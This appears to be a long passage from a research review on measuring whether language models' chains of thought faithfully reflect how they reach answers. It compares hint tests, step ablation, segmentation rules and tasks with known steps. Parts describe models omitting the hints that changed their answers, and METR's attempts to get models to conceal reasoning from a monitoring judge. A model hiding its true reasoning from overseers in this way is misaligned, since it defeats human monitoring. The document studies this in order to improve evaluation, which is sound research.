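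Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis, which splits a cause's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through something else. They found evidence that a hint can influence a model's answer partly through a chain of thought that never mentions the hint. Such a chain helps produce the answer rather than only justifying it afterward, but a reader still can't learn from it that the hint was the main reason the answer changed.

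They also propose faithful@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled chains admits the hint. If *c* out of *n* chains admit it, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. In the first version, the score for Gemma with a professor's opinion came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from tight limits on length. But drawing 16 chains does not give any of them more room. If each chain had only a 13% chance of admitting the hint, the probability that at least one of 16 would do so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. Someone who reads a single chain would still usually see no admission.

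The score hardly rose with *k* when the hint was in metadata or in black squares marking the answer. By their own criterion, those omissions are genuine unfaithfulness. In the published version, they add that they do not claim all chains are faithful, only that the absence of hint words does not prove a chain unfaithful. That narrower claim is reasonable, but it leaves open which causes a chain has to disclose, much as the label "step skipping" left open which steps are essential. A hint that changed the answer seems critical under any definition, but it will be harder to decide whether weaker influences are.

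### When either route would do

Ablation avoids the question of what a chain ought to mention, but it has a problem with chains that contain two sufficient routes. Suppose a model works out the price of the pens by Route A and then by Route B, and would answer 27 if its chain contained either calculation.

| What the evaluator removes | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Route A | 27 |
| Route B | 27 |
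| Both routes | Some other number |

Let *a* be 1 if Route A is present and 0 if it is not, and define *b* the same way for Route B. The model answers 27 when max(*a*, *b*) = 1. If both routes are present, removing Route A has an effect of max(1, 1) − max(0, 1) = 0, and removing Route B instead has the same effect. An evaluator who assumes that a step with zero effect was unused would conclude that the model used neither route, even though its answer depends on having at least one of them.

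The same thing can happen within a single route. If the evaluator deletes "12 × 3 = 36" but leaves "36 less a quarter is 27", the next step still contains the 36 that the evaluator meant to remove.

Basu and Chakraborty recognise the problem and try to limit it with a bound. If a model has *k* independent routes, each sufficient for the answer, they argue that removing one step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them. Necessity is then at most 1/*k*, which gives

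k ≤ 1 / necessity

GPT-5.4's necessity on the film reviews was 0.1%. Basu and Chakraborty reject redundancy as an explanation because they infer that it would require the model to have at least 1,000 routes to a verdict of positive or negative, which is absurd.

The inference reverses the inequality. With a necessity of 0.001, the bound implies that *k* is at most 1,000, which allows for a *k* of 2. The bound is also much looser than it needs to be. As the pens example shows, two separate and fully sufficient routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because the second survives whenever the evaluator removes a step from the first. The 1/*k* figure would make more sense for a model that picked one of its *k* routes at random and ignored the others, but then the others would not be backups.

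Low necessity could mean that GPT-5.4 reasons about film reviews by several routes, or that it recognises the tone of the review and writes the reasons afterwards. The second explanation seems quite likely for such an easy task.

Another of their results looks more like redundancy. Kimi-K2.5 answered 96% of the grade-school mathematics problems correctly with a chain and 2% without one, yet removing a single step changed only 1.4% of its answers. Basu and Chakraborty take this to mean that the particular steps are interchangeable, but the figures would be the same if the remaining steps made up for the missing one. The 2% may not be a fair measure of what the model can do in a short reply, because without a chain it also scored only 3% on the film reviews, far below guessing.

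### Removing steps together

In response, the evaluator can remove several steps at once. If the evaluator deletes both routes from the pens chain and the answer changes, the chain mattered. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses joint removal to reduce a chain to a core set of steps. It treats importance as a matter of degree, lowest for the steps removed first and highest for the core.

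Joint removal can detect redundancy, but a chain of ten steps has 1,023 possible sets of steps to remove, so evaluators have to search selectively. The order of the search can then decide the result. If the search tries to remove Route A first, it succeeds and keeps Route B as the core, and the reverse happens if it tries Route B first. Reporting only one core would be as arbitrary as choosing one of the two routes as the reference.

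Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, avoid the search by testing each step in two situations. They slightly alter the numbers in a step and measure how much this changes the model's confidence in its original answer, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered as well. The score is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

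Suppose, as an invented example, that a chain has already reached 27 by Route A when it comes to the Route B step "12 × 2.25 = 27". With Route A intact, the model's confidence in 27 is 0.99 after the original step and 0.97 after an altered one. With Route A altered, its confidence is 0.85 after the original step and 0.15 after the altered one. Averaging the two differences gives a score of ½ (0.02 + 0.70) = 0.36, whereas a test with the earlier steps intact would give only 0.02. Testing a step in Route A doesn't require altering Route B, because the model has to answer immediately after the step under test, before it has written Route B.

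This improves on deleting one step from an otherwise intact chain. But the second half of the score only shows that the model would follow Route B if Route A were wrong. Route B can therefore score well even if the model didn't use it when Route A was right.

Even so, many steps have low scores. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those from Kimi-K2.6. Zhao and colleagues then removed many steps at once. Accuracy mostly held up when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. If the low-scoring steps had mainly been backups for one another, removing half the chain should have lowered accuracy more. This is better evidence than single deletions that models can do without many of their steps, at least while the most influential ones remain.

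Whether a model can do without a step is a different question from whether it used the step. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) truncated 1,880 correct chains from four models and forced the models to answer. The models could lose an average of 61% to 93% of the steps, depending on the model and benchmark, and still answer correctly. In six of the eight model-benchmark combinations, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the chains. Zhai and colleagues say that they measure only whether the model still needs a step, not whether writing it served no purpose.

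As Angdembay and colleagues note, a capable model may also redo the missing work. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly whichever step it restarts from. If the evaluator deletes both routes from the pens chain, most current models would work out 27 again from the price, the discount and the quantity. Removing both routes then doesn't change the answer either, even if the model originally took its answer from the chain.

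Ablation is more informative when the answer changes than when it does not. If the evaluator changes "36 less a quarter is 27" to "36 less a quarter is 28" and the model then answers 28, the model almost certainly used that step. If deleting a step produces an unrelated answer, the evidence is weaker, because the gap itself may have confused the model. Results also depend on where the evaluator divides the steps. If the answer stays the same, the model may never have used the step, may have had another copy of the information, or may have worked it out again.

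Developers who want shorter chains can still make use of unchanged answers. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 300 chains from which they had removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps. Its average chain on competition mathematics fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. Developers don't need to know whether the removed steps were unused or duplicated other work, but that distinction matters for process faithfulness. An unchanged answer would be more informative on a problem that the model cannot solve without writing out its work.

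## What counts as one step

All five views depend on deciding where each step begins and ends, because no one can label a step, match it with a reference or remove it until that is settled. Even Liu and colleagues, who measure how much one step depends on others, start with a chain already divided into steps. Planted-hint tests are the main exception, since they require only a judgment of the whole chain.

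Researchers have no agreed rule for dividing a continuous reasoning chain into steps (segmentation). In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules in use, found no consensus on what a reasoning step is, and split chains at blank lines because that seemed to be the most common choice. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also splits chains at blank lines, and acknowledges little empirical evidence for any such rule.

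### Five ways to cut one chain

Suppose a model answers the pens problem in three short paragraphs:

> First, the full price is:
>
> 12 × 3 = 36.
>
> A quarter off leaves 27. Wait, let me check that. 12 × 2.25 = 27. So the answer is 27.

| Rule | Where the cuts fall | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | After each sentence | 5 |
| Blank lines | At each blank line | 3 |
| Discourse markers | Before "First", "Wait" and "So" | 3 |
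| Special markers | Wherever the model writes a marker meaning "next step" | Up to the model |
| Purpose | Where the model stops doing one thing and starts another | 2 or 3 |

Splitting the text at blank lines or at discourse markers gives three steps either way, but the boundaries differ. With blank lines, the first step is an introduction with no result, and the last contains a calculation, a check and the answer. Splitting at discourse markers separates the check from the rest.

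Belkhiter and colleagues object to counting each sentence as a step, because a step in mathematics often takes several sentences. Splitting at blank lines can also break up a single step, or combine several into one, because models use blank lines for layout. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that a blank line can fall in the middle of a piece of code, a derivation or a list of cases, so they cut only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence. This rule would join the first two paragraphs above. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) splits at line breaks and then merges neighbouring pieces, treating opening words such as "so" and "but" as signs of a real transition.

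Rules based on discourse markers differ. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, cut at words like "Therefore" and "However" and merge any piece shorter than 100 characters with the next. *ATTNPO* (2026) separates every passage that begins with a word like "Wait" from the text before it, so that training can penalise redundant checking. That makes sense for shortening chains, but an evaluator who adopted the rule would also be assuming that checks are separate from the work they check.

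A model can also mark the steps itself. Belkhiter and colleagues consider this unreliable when it depends on a prompt, because models have not been trained for it. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, therefore trained two models to do it. They first had a larger model divide correct solutions according to three rules: a step serves one purpose, its lines form an unbroken argument, and a new step begins when the work enters a new phase, such as moving from solving to checking. *AbductionBench* (2026) uses a segmenting model that keeps a chain's own numbering, bullets or similar divisions where they exist, and otherwise treats each inferential move as a step. Two models that reason identically can then be assigned different steps because one of them writes its reasoning as a numbered list and the other does not.

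Dividing reasoning by purpose comes closest to what people usually mean by a step, but the divisions are hard to reproduce. Wang and colleagues observe that a language model divides the same long chain differently from one run to the next, and may alter the text while doing so. They don't report how often either problem occurs. Xiong and colleagues guarded against alteration by generating eight divisions of each solution and keeping only those that reproduced the original text exactly. The divisions they kept could still have boundaries in different places.

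Banfi and colleagues compared their marker rule with GPT-5 Mini's division of 545 chains into steps. 91.5% of the steps matched, and nearly all the others should have been split further. This agreement is encouraging but not quite independent, because GPT-5 Mini had helped compile the list of markers. They also tried grouping sentences by similarity of meaning, but the groups often reflected sentence length and stock phrases instead of the reasoning. They call segmentation "underdetermined", which seems right.

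### What changes with the rule

Some results change fairly little when the rule for dividing reasoning into steps changes. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning into 17 kinds of mental process, such as deduction and self-monitoring. They split the text at blank lines, and 82.2% of the resulting segments contained exactly one kind. On a sample of 100 chains, splitting by sentence instead raised that share from 73.2% to 89.0% and the average number of segments per chain from 111.7 to 182.3. The mix of processes stayed broadly similar. The largest changes were a rise of 6.15% in deduction and a fall of 3.34% in reorganising earlier information.

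Those changes are small, but so are some of the effects researchers look for. One of Chen and colleagues' main findings is that the share of steps that reorganise information is a little over four percentage points lower in chains with wrong answers. That comparison is probably safe, because they split both groups of chains by the same rule and most of the chains came from one model. Comparisons between models are riskier. MiniMax-M2 averaged 431 steps per chain and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 139, but we can't tell from the count alone whether MiniMax-M2 reasoned at greater length or just left more blank lines.

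Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, shows that a reasonable rule for dividing chains into steps can fail on some of them. He was reproducing a method for predicting whether a model's answer is correct. The model completes the solution five times from each step boundary, and the researcher records how much the five answers vary. A chain passes if this variation never rises by more than a tiny tolerance from one step to the next. Cochran preregistered blank lines as the step boundaries and excluded any chain with fewer than two usable steps. This removed between 0.0% and 14.0% of chains, depending on the model and the benchmark.

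The 14.0% came from Mistral-7B on grade-school mathematics, and Cochran traced it to his own prompt. The prompt asked for each step on its own line, but the program split steps only at blank lines. Mistral followed the instruction literally, so the program often counted its whole solution as one step. In a sample of 100 Mistral chains, the rule excluded 14, all of which would have had at least two units if he had split them at every line break. The median chain had 2 units when split at blank lines and 8 when split at every line break. For Qwen2.5-7B, which does insert blank lines, the medians were 7 and 25.

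The rule also affected the chains that remained. On the grade-school problems, 69.3% of Mistral's chains passed and 56.3% of Qwen's, but the median Mistral chain had two transitions at which the variation could rise, while the median Qwen chain had four. If the variation has the same independent chance *p* of not rising at every transition, then Mistral's *p* is about √0.693 = 0.83 and Qwen's is about 0.563^(1/4) = 0.87. This calculation is crude because it treats every chain as having the median length, but it puts Qwen slightly ahead. The 13-point gap in Mistral's favour may therefore come entirely from how the rule cuts chains into steps. Cochran planned to repeat the analysis under another rule but has not yet done so.

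How reasoning is divided into steps also matters in training. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how important each step is and penalises the unimportant ones. Blocks of about 350 tokens worked best, though they aren't steps in the ordinary sense. Splitting at sentences gave shorter responses but noticeably lower accuracy, probably because the importance of a fragment is hard to estimate.

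### A score with a moving denominator

Many evaluations report the share of a model's steps that are unfaithful. Suppose a chain contains one false claim. If the evaluator divides the chain into 4 steps, 25% of them are unfaithful, compared with 10% if the evaluator divides it into 10. In both cases, the verdict on the whole chain is that it contains a false claim.

This can reverse a ranking. In the invented example below, two models each make one false claim. Model P writes a few long paragraphs, and Model Q starts a new paragraph with every sentence.

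| Model | Paragraphs | Sentences | Faulty paragraphs | Faulty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 20 | 25% | 5% |
| Q | 10 | 10 | 10% | 10% |

P looks much worse by paragraphs and better by sentences.

The same thing happens in an example that Xiong and colleagues published to illustrate their rules. A small model is simplifying a fraction of complex numbers, with *z* = *x* + *yi*, and it drops the −*i* when it rewrites *z* − *i* + 2 as (*x* + 2) + *yi*. Splitting the text at blank lines produces five steps from the start of the passage to just after the error. Only one of them contains the error, and two of the others are introductory phrases that make no claim to check. Splitting by purpose puts the whole passage in a single step, which counts as faulty.

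How reasoning is divided into steps can also change the label a passage gets. Xiong and colleagues label steps automatically by estimating the model's chance of reaching the right answer before and after each one. In one version, a step is labeled good if the chance afterwards is more than 0.8 times the chance before. Suppose the chance falls from 60% to 50% over one sentence and to 42% over the next. If each sentence is its own step, the ratios are 0.83 and 0.84, so both are labeled good. If the two sentences form one step, the ratio is 0.70, so that step is labeled bad.

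Even the verdict on the whole chain is stable only if the judge makes no mistakes. A judge that wrongly faults 2% of sound steps will fault at least one step in about 8% of sound chains with 4 steps (1 − 0.98⁴) and 18% of those with 10 (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Under some definitions, dividing a chain into more steps can make it fail even if the judge makes no mistakes. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) counts an output as consistent only if each part either supports the same answer as the text before it or explains the change. It treats the reasoning as one part. Dividing the reasoning into steps would add comparisons without removing any, so some outputs that now pass would fail and none that now fail would pass.

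Routes A and C show how a coarse chain can look like one with a gap. Suppose the reference is the three-step Route C and a model writes all of it in one paragraph. A program that cuts at blank lines and pairs each chain step with at most one reference step will leave two reference steps unmatched, even though the text contains all three. If the model writes Route A instead, the 9 is missing from the text, and an annotator who expects one operation per step may mark this as "step skipping", a label from FaithCoT-Bench. Shen and colleagues then compare models by how many of their chains are unfaithful, so a model that habitually writes like Route A could do worse than one that writes like Route C, even if they make the same mistakes.

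### What the remedies can fix

One remedy is to score claims instead of steps. This removes much of the influence of layout, because "First, the full price is:" and "Wait, let me check that" aren't claims and so aren't counted. But an evaluator still has to decide whether "A quarter off leaves 27" is one claim or two, since it implies both that a quarter of 36 is 9 and that 36 − 9 is 27. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found this problem in FActScore, which measures how many of the claims in a text are supported by a source. The score depended on the method used to divide the text into claims, and a higher score did not necessarily mean a better division. Small changes to the prompt had little effect on the score, though. Giving the model fewer worked examples added 1.3 claims per text on average but moved the score by only 0.06%.

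Evaluators can instead accept an error location that is one step off, as in the physics pilot. However, a step may be a short line or a long paragraph, and the tolerance is much looser when a chain is divided into fewer steps. Two people picking steps at random will land within one step of each other 62.5% of the time in a chain of 4 steps, compared with 28% in a chain of 10. A better method is for annotators to highlight the words where the error occurs and for evaluators to set the tolerance as a number of words, although neither kind of tolerance solves the problem with the denominator.

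Comparing links between claims is more promising when routes differ only in detail. The 27 traces back to the 36 in both Route A and Route C, so an evaluator who checks only for that link gets the same result for both. Banfi and colleagues also merge steps that repeat the same content, so restating a result gives a chain no advantage. This merging affected 10.8% of their steps.

But a link connects two steps, so moving a step boundary can remove it. Liu and colleagues count only dependence on earlier steps. If the calculations of 36 and 27 are in the same step, the score leaves out the second's dependence on the first. They also measure inefficiency, the share of dependence that goes to steps that don't lead to the answer. In the three-paragraph chain above, the blank-line rule puts the check in the same step as the answer's derivation, so the check could not count as a detour.

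Reporting results under two segmentation rules is the least ambitious remedy and probably the most useful. It doesn't establish which rule is right, but it shows readers which conclusions depend on the choice. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* tests its results under alternative rules for this reason, and Chen and colleagues did so on their 100 chains. Using two rules would have exposed the reversal between Models P and Q immediately. The rules should differ in kind, such as sentences and purposes, because two variants of the blank-line rule could share a bias. Evaluators should also publish the number of steps per chain and the share of chains excluded for each model, which is how Cochran's problem was discovered.

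### Why ablation suffers most

Of the five views, testing the model is the most affected by bad segmentation when it relies on step ablation. In the others, researchers can often fix the segmentation afterwards. If annotators have highlighted a false claim, for example, a program can assign it to a sentence, a paragraph or any other unit without asking them again. Segmentation affects recall-based scores even less, because the reference sets the same denominator for every model. It has more effect on judging without a reference, because the number of steps depends on how each model lays out its reasoning.

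In an ablation test, changing how the chain is split into steps changes the experiment. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem without its chain, and one paragraph of the chain reads "12 × 3 = 36. 36 less a quarter is 27". If the evaluator deletes only the first sentence, the 27 is still there. If they delete only the second, the model can finish from the 36. Neither deletion changes the answer, so 0 of 2 steps are necessary when each sentence is a step. Deleting the whole paragraph does change the answer, so 1 of 1 is necessary when the paragraph is the step. The evaluator cannot work out the paragraph result from the sentence results without running the model again.

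Researchers could measure how the rule for dividing chains into steps affects model rankings. They would collect chains from perhaps ten models on the same problems and have annotators highlight every false claim without seeing any step boundaries. They would then divide each chain by sentences, blank lines, discourse markers and purpose, and calculate each model's share of faulty steps under each rule. The chains and labels would stay fixed, so any change in the ranking would come from the rule. The main result would be how many of the 45 pairs of models change order. Resampling the problems would show which pairs were too close to rank under any one rule, and repeating the division by purpose several times would show how much the ranking changes when only the segmenting model's choices vary.

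For ablation, researchers would have to repeat the removals under each rule. Removing a longer step removes more text, which alone may change the answer, so they would also need to remove random passages of the same lengths.

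## Whether tasks with known steps can settle the dispute

Nobody can say which measure of process faithfulness is right on an ordinary problem, because nobody knows which steps the model used. Some researchers therefore build a task, or alter a model, so that they know in advance what the answer should depend on. If a measure then gives the wrong result, the measure is at fault, rather than the annotators' preference for one solution path over another.

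### Decisions that follow from a fixed rule

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) use four tasks in which the model fills in an intermediate structure and a fixed rule turns that structure into a decision. In one task, the model marks a student's chemistry answer against a checklist, and the mark is the number of points it ticks. In the paper's example, the model ticks seven points and gives a mark of 7. The researchers then change one tick to a cross, leave the question and the student's answer unchanged, and ask for the mark again. The mark should now be 6, and in this case the model gives 6.

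The researchers introduced an error into the model's structure if it was right, and replaced it with the correct one if it was wrong. The model then had to give its decision immediately after the edited structure, without commenting on it. They tested 12 open-weight models with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters, all well behind today's best, and switched off the reasoning mode in those that had one. The table gives averages over the 12 models, calculated from the researchers' figures.

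| Task | Structure | Decision | Matches original structure | Matches edited structure | Matches both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry marking | Checklist of 6 to 8 points | Mark | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | 1 to 7 yes-or-no answers | Claim supported or refuted | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking a statement against a table | Formal query | True or false | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Value of each variable, line by line | Output | 46% | 30% | 23% |

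Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between the first and last of these percentages, and take it as a sign that models seem to use their structures without really depending on them. But the gap can't be negative, and mistakes in applying the rule would be enough to make it positive. A model that always worked from the structure but applied the rule correctly only 80% of the time would match the original in 80% of cases and both in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, a gap of 16 points. The average gap for chemistry marking is about 18 points, but models matched the edited checklists nearly as often as the originals, so most of that gap could come from miscounting.

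The drop in match rate from the original to the edited structure is a better sign that a model has another source for its answer. It is about 15 points for fact-checking and 16 for programs. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own account of a program's variables 74% of the time and the edited account only 17% of the time. One of the published programs adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the researchers change the intermediate value from 4 to 7, so the output should become 14. A model that handles such programs well can surely double 7. If it answers 8, it has probably recomputed the answer from the program, which is still in the prompt.

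However, 8 is the correct output. Models aren't told in the standard prompt that anyone might alter the structure, so a model that ignores a false value may be doing what the user wants. Stronger instructions sometimes helped. When the prompt described the structure as the ultimate truth, Qwen-3 32B's rate of matching both structures on fact-checking rose from 50% to 76%, but the same instructions made almost no difference to Qwen3-235B on programs. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model used the program or the listed values before the edit, when the two agreed. This is the redundancy problem again, because the model could have reached the answer from the question alone.

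The models' results without any structure support the same conclusion. They averaged 82% accuracy on fact-checking and 27% on chemistry marking, so they could often reach the correct verdict on a claim directly but seldom the correct mark. Even the rule is a little unclear in fact-checking, because the instructions require the model to base its verdict on the answers but leave how to combine them to worked examples.

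Models also followed an error added to a correct structure more often than they followed a correction to a wrong structure. This may be partly because the corrections all come from problems where the model had already made a mistake, which are presumably harder.

Somov and colleagues then had the models pass the structure to a program that applied the rule, and the gap fell below 3 points in most cases. A teacher who wants a corrected checklist to change the mark should probably use such a program. But the result is ambiguous evidence about how the models reason, because the program removes both their arithmetic errors and their opportunity to answer from the question, so we can't tell which caused the gap.

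### Clues too complex to use without writing

The evaluation organisation METR tried to use questions that were too difficult for models to answer without a clue. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), it gave models mathematics questions that they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, along with a clue that gave away the answer. A model that then answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

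METR used questions with whole-number answers because multiple choice had made it unsafe to infer that a clue led the model to the right answer. When METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 multiple-choice questions without clues, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. Someone who had added a clue before the second run could easily have concluded that the clue caused those 16 changes.

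Some clues state the answer outright, while others require a calculation, such as adding 59 to the number of characters in a Latin phrase. METR tested which clues needed written reasoning by asking each model to state the number immediately, using 100 variations of each clue. It classed a clue as needing written reasoning if the model was right no more than 1% of the time, and excluded clues that the model couldn't solve reliably even with reasoning. The models tended to ignore the clues, so METR used a rather unnatural prompt that pushed them to solve the clue instead of the question.

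METR collected 21,272 responses from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B to clues that needed written reasoning. The model plausibly hid both the steps and its use of the clue in only three of them. Expert prompt writers spent 119 hours trying to make the models conceal their reasoning, but could not change this finding for the difficult clues.

A chain passed this test if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. METR's example uses the clue "7 + 8 * 2" and a chain that includes a dream about having to multiply 8 by 2 and, later, the question of what 16 plus 7 is. The chain passes despite the invented dream because it contains both steps of the calculation. When METR required the chain to acknowledge the clue, as planted-hint tests usually do, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

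The result makes sense, because if a model can't work out a number without writing, some of the computation has to happen in the writing, where a reader has a fair chance of finding it. Using such problems also avoids a weakness of ablation on easy ones, where the model can redo whatever the evaluator deletes.

The number of responses makes the evidence look broader than it is. Only about 55 clues needed written reasoning, and many of them shared templates. METR combined these clues with three models, six prompts and about 100 questions. METR also can't be sure that the three exceptions are real, since a model might have solved the hard question after all.

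One response METR published is harder to explain that way. The clue was the number of characters in the Latin phrase plus 59, which comes to 113. In its chain of thought, the model discusses a question about sets of whole numbers, never mentions the phrase, and stops without reaching a result. It then answers 113. Perhaps it could count the characters silently more often than METR's check suggested, or perhaps writing about something else gave it enough extra computation to do so. In the second case, the model needed to write something, though not those particular steps.

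With easy clues, by contrast, models could read off the answer at once, and their chains often showed neither the steps nor the clue. A judge model that was given the question and the chain, but not the clue, still detected about 99% of these cases, because an answer without supporting steps looks suspicious. Across all clues, it wrongly flagged 3.8% of the chains in which the model had actually solved the question. METR warns that its odd prompts probably made detection easier.

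Detecting that a model used some clue doesn't show which steps it used, and METR's argument has little bearing on an ordinary chain on an easy problem. Any current model can work out the price of 12 pens without writing out the steps, so Route A may appear in the chain whether or not the model used it. More problems also become easy as models improve, and these three models date from 2025.

### Pairs of explanations with a known difference

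Unlike those two experiments, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) compares rival measures directly. Its method, called Causal Diagnosticity, is to edit two copies of a model so that both give the same answer for different reasons. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one copy should say no because it takes her to be a researcher, and the other because it takes her to be a lawyer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

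Each metric scores both explanations on the same copy. It earns 1 point if it gives the faithful explanation the higher score, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. Its diagnosticity is the average over all pairs, which would be about 0.5 for random scores.

The researchers usually edited a model by putting the new fact in its prompt, and they supplied the explanations instead of letting the model write them. The table shows the results for five metrics that apply to chains of thought. Each cell gives the figure for Qwen2.5-7B first and Gemma-2-9B second. Both models are small and old.

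| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens: replace the explanation with dots | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early answering: cut the explanation short | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
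| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP: compare which input words influence the answer and the explanation | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |

The filler-tokens metric did best overall and was the only one significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. Except for CC-SHAP, these versions of the metrics measure how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer itself changed, the filler-tokens score fell from 0.828 to 0.500 on fact-checking with Qwen. Many ablation studies count only changed answers, so they may discard most of the available information.

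However, the ranking depends on the test setup and the model. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, filler tokens scored between 0.485 and 0.528 on the four tasks, about the same as guessing, and paraphrasing scored higher. Those explanations often failed to reflect the edits, so it is unclear how many pairs still had a faithful and an unfaithful member. Editing the model's parameters instead of its prompt lowered the filler-token score on counting from 0.630 to 0.496, although these edits seemed to work better than the prompt edits. Scores also varied with model size. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the filler-token score rose from 0.663 to 0.903 on counting and fell from 0.934 to 0.218 on analogies.

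The analogy figures deserve little weight in any case. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies, probably because the edit had not overridden the model's existing association between a famous capital and its country.

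There is also a question about what filler tokens detects when it succeeds. Its score for an explanation is

score = confidence with the explanation − confidence with dots

In one variant, a single set of dots replaces the whole explanation. The confidence with dots is then the same for both explanations, so it cancels out of the comparison, as long as the model's answer is the same with each:

score(faithful) − score(unfaithful) = confidence with the faithful one − confidence with the unfaithful one

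The metric therefore gives a higher score to whichever explanation makes the model more confident in its answer. If the prompt states that Rihanna is a researcher, an explanation that agrees will presumably score higher than one that calls her a lawyer. This makes the metric a reasonable way to find explanations that conflict with the prompt, which is close to measuring context faithfulness. But Routes A and B are both consistent with the pens question and both lead to 27, so the model might be equally confident in 27 given either one, regardless of which it would have used itself.

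### From one route to several

All three designs fix part of the task but leave open some of the steps a model could take. A rule fixes what the decision should depend on, yet the models predicting a program's output often seem to have gone back to the program. METR can be fairly confident that a model used a clue, but there can be several ways to solve the clue. One example in METR's instructions to its judge is (47 + 85) % 4, where % gives the remainder after division. The instructions list the steps as adding the numbers to get 132 and then taking the remainder, 0. A model could also take the remainders first, 3 and 1, add them to get 4, and take the remainder again to get 0.

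The analogy task comes closest to the problem of several routes to the same answer. "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to France" works because both cities are capitals, and also because each is a city in its country. Zaman and Srivastava edit the capitals so that only the second relation still holds. Even if the edits had worked, they would have made one route false, whereas in the disputes among annotators both routes remain valid.

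A task with one valid route can't favor any of the five views, because they all give the same result. If the model writes down the only route and uses it, the chain matches a single reference, it matches the best of several references, a competent judge accepts each step, and annotators have nothing to disagree about. Changing a step the model depends on changes the answer. High scores on such tasks show that a measure works where the choice between views doesn't matter.

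Tasks with known steps are better for ruling out metrics than for choosing among the rest, because low scores are more useful than high ones. If a metric can't distinguish "researcher" from "lawyer" after a successful edit, there is little reason to trust it on two correct solutions to a physics problem.

### A test with two known routes

A more informative test would allow two valid routes to the answer and control which one the model uses. Suppose a price list gives a pen's full price as 3 pounds, its discount as 25% and its sale price as 2.25 pounds. Route A uses the full price and the discount, while Route B uses only the sale price. Both give 27 pounds for 12 pens.

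Researchers could train four versions of one model on price lists where the two prices disagree. Each version would be trained to answer by one route and to write a chain showing either the same route or the other. To check that the training had worked, they would change the sale price to 2.50. A version that answers by Route A should still give 27, and one that answers by Route B should give 30. They would then test the measures on ordinary lists, where every version answers 27 and writes a valid chain.

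| Answer follows | Chain shows | Answer if the sale price is 2.50 | Score against Route A | Best of A and B | Does the chain report the route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 27 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A | B | 27 | 0 | 1 | No |
| B | A | 30 | 1 | 1 | No |
| B | B | 30 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Scoring against Route A gives the right answer about process faithfulness in two of the four rows, which is no better than chance. The best-of-references score is 1 in every row, and a judge without a reference should also accept all four chains, so neither method would identify the two misleading ones. A successful measure of process faithfulness would separate the first and last rows from the middle two.

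Step ablation might not be able to do this. A version could work out 27 silently from the full price and then write an accurate account of Route A. Changing the written 36 would not change its answer, so the evaluator might call the chain unfaithful even though it describes the right route. That verdict would be a mistake if a faithful chain only has to report how the model reached its answer, but Barez and colleagues require the chain to help produce the answer. The test would at least show which of these two properties a measure detects.

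A model might use the sale price when the two prices conflict and the full price when they agree, so the researchers would need a further check. They could delete the sale price. If a version trained on Route B then fails, even though the full price and the discount remain, the model is not using Route A as a backup.

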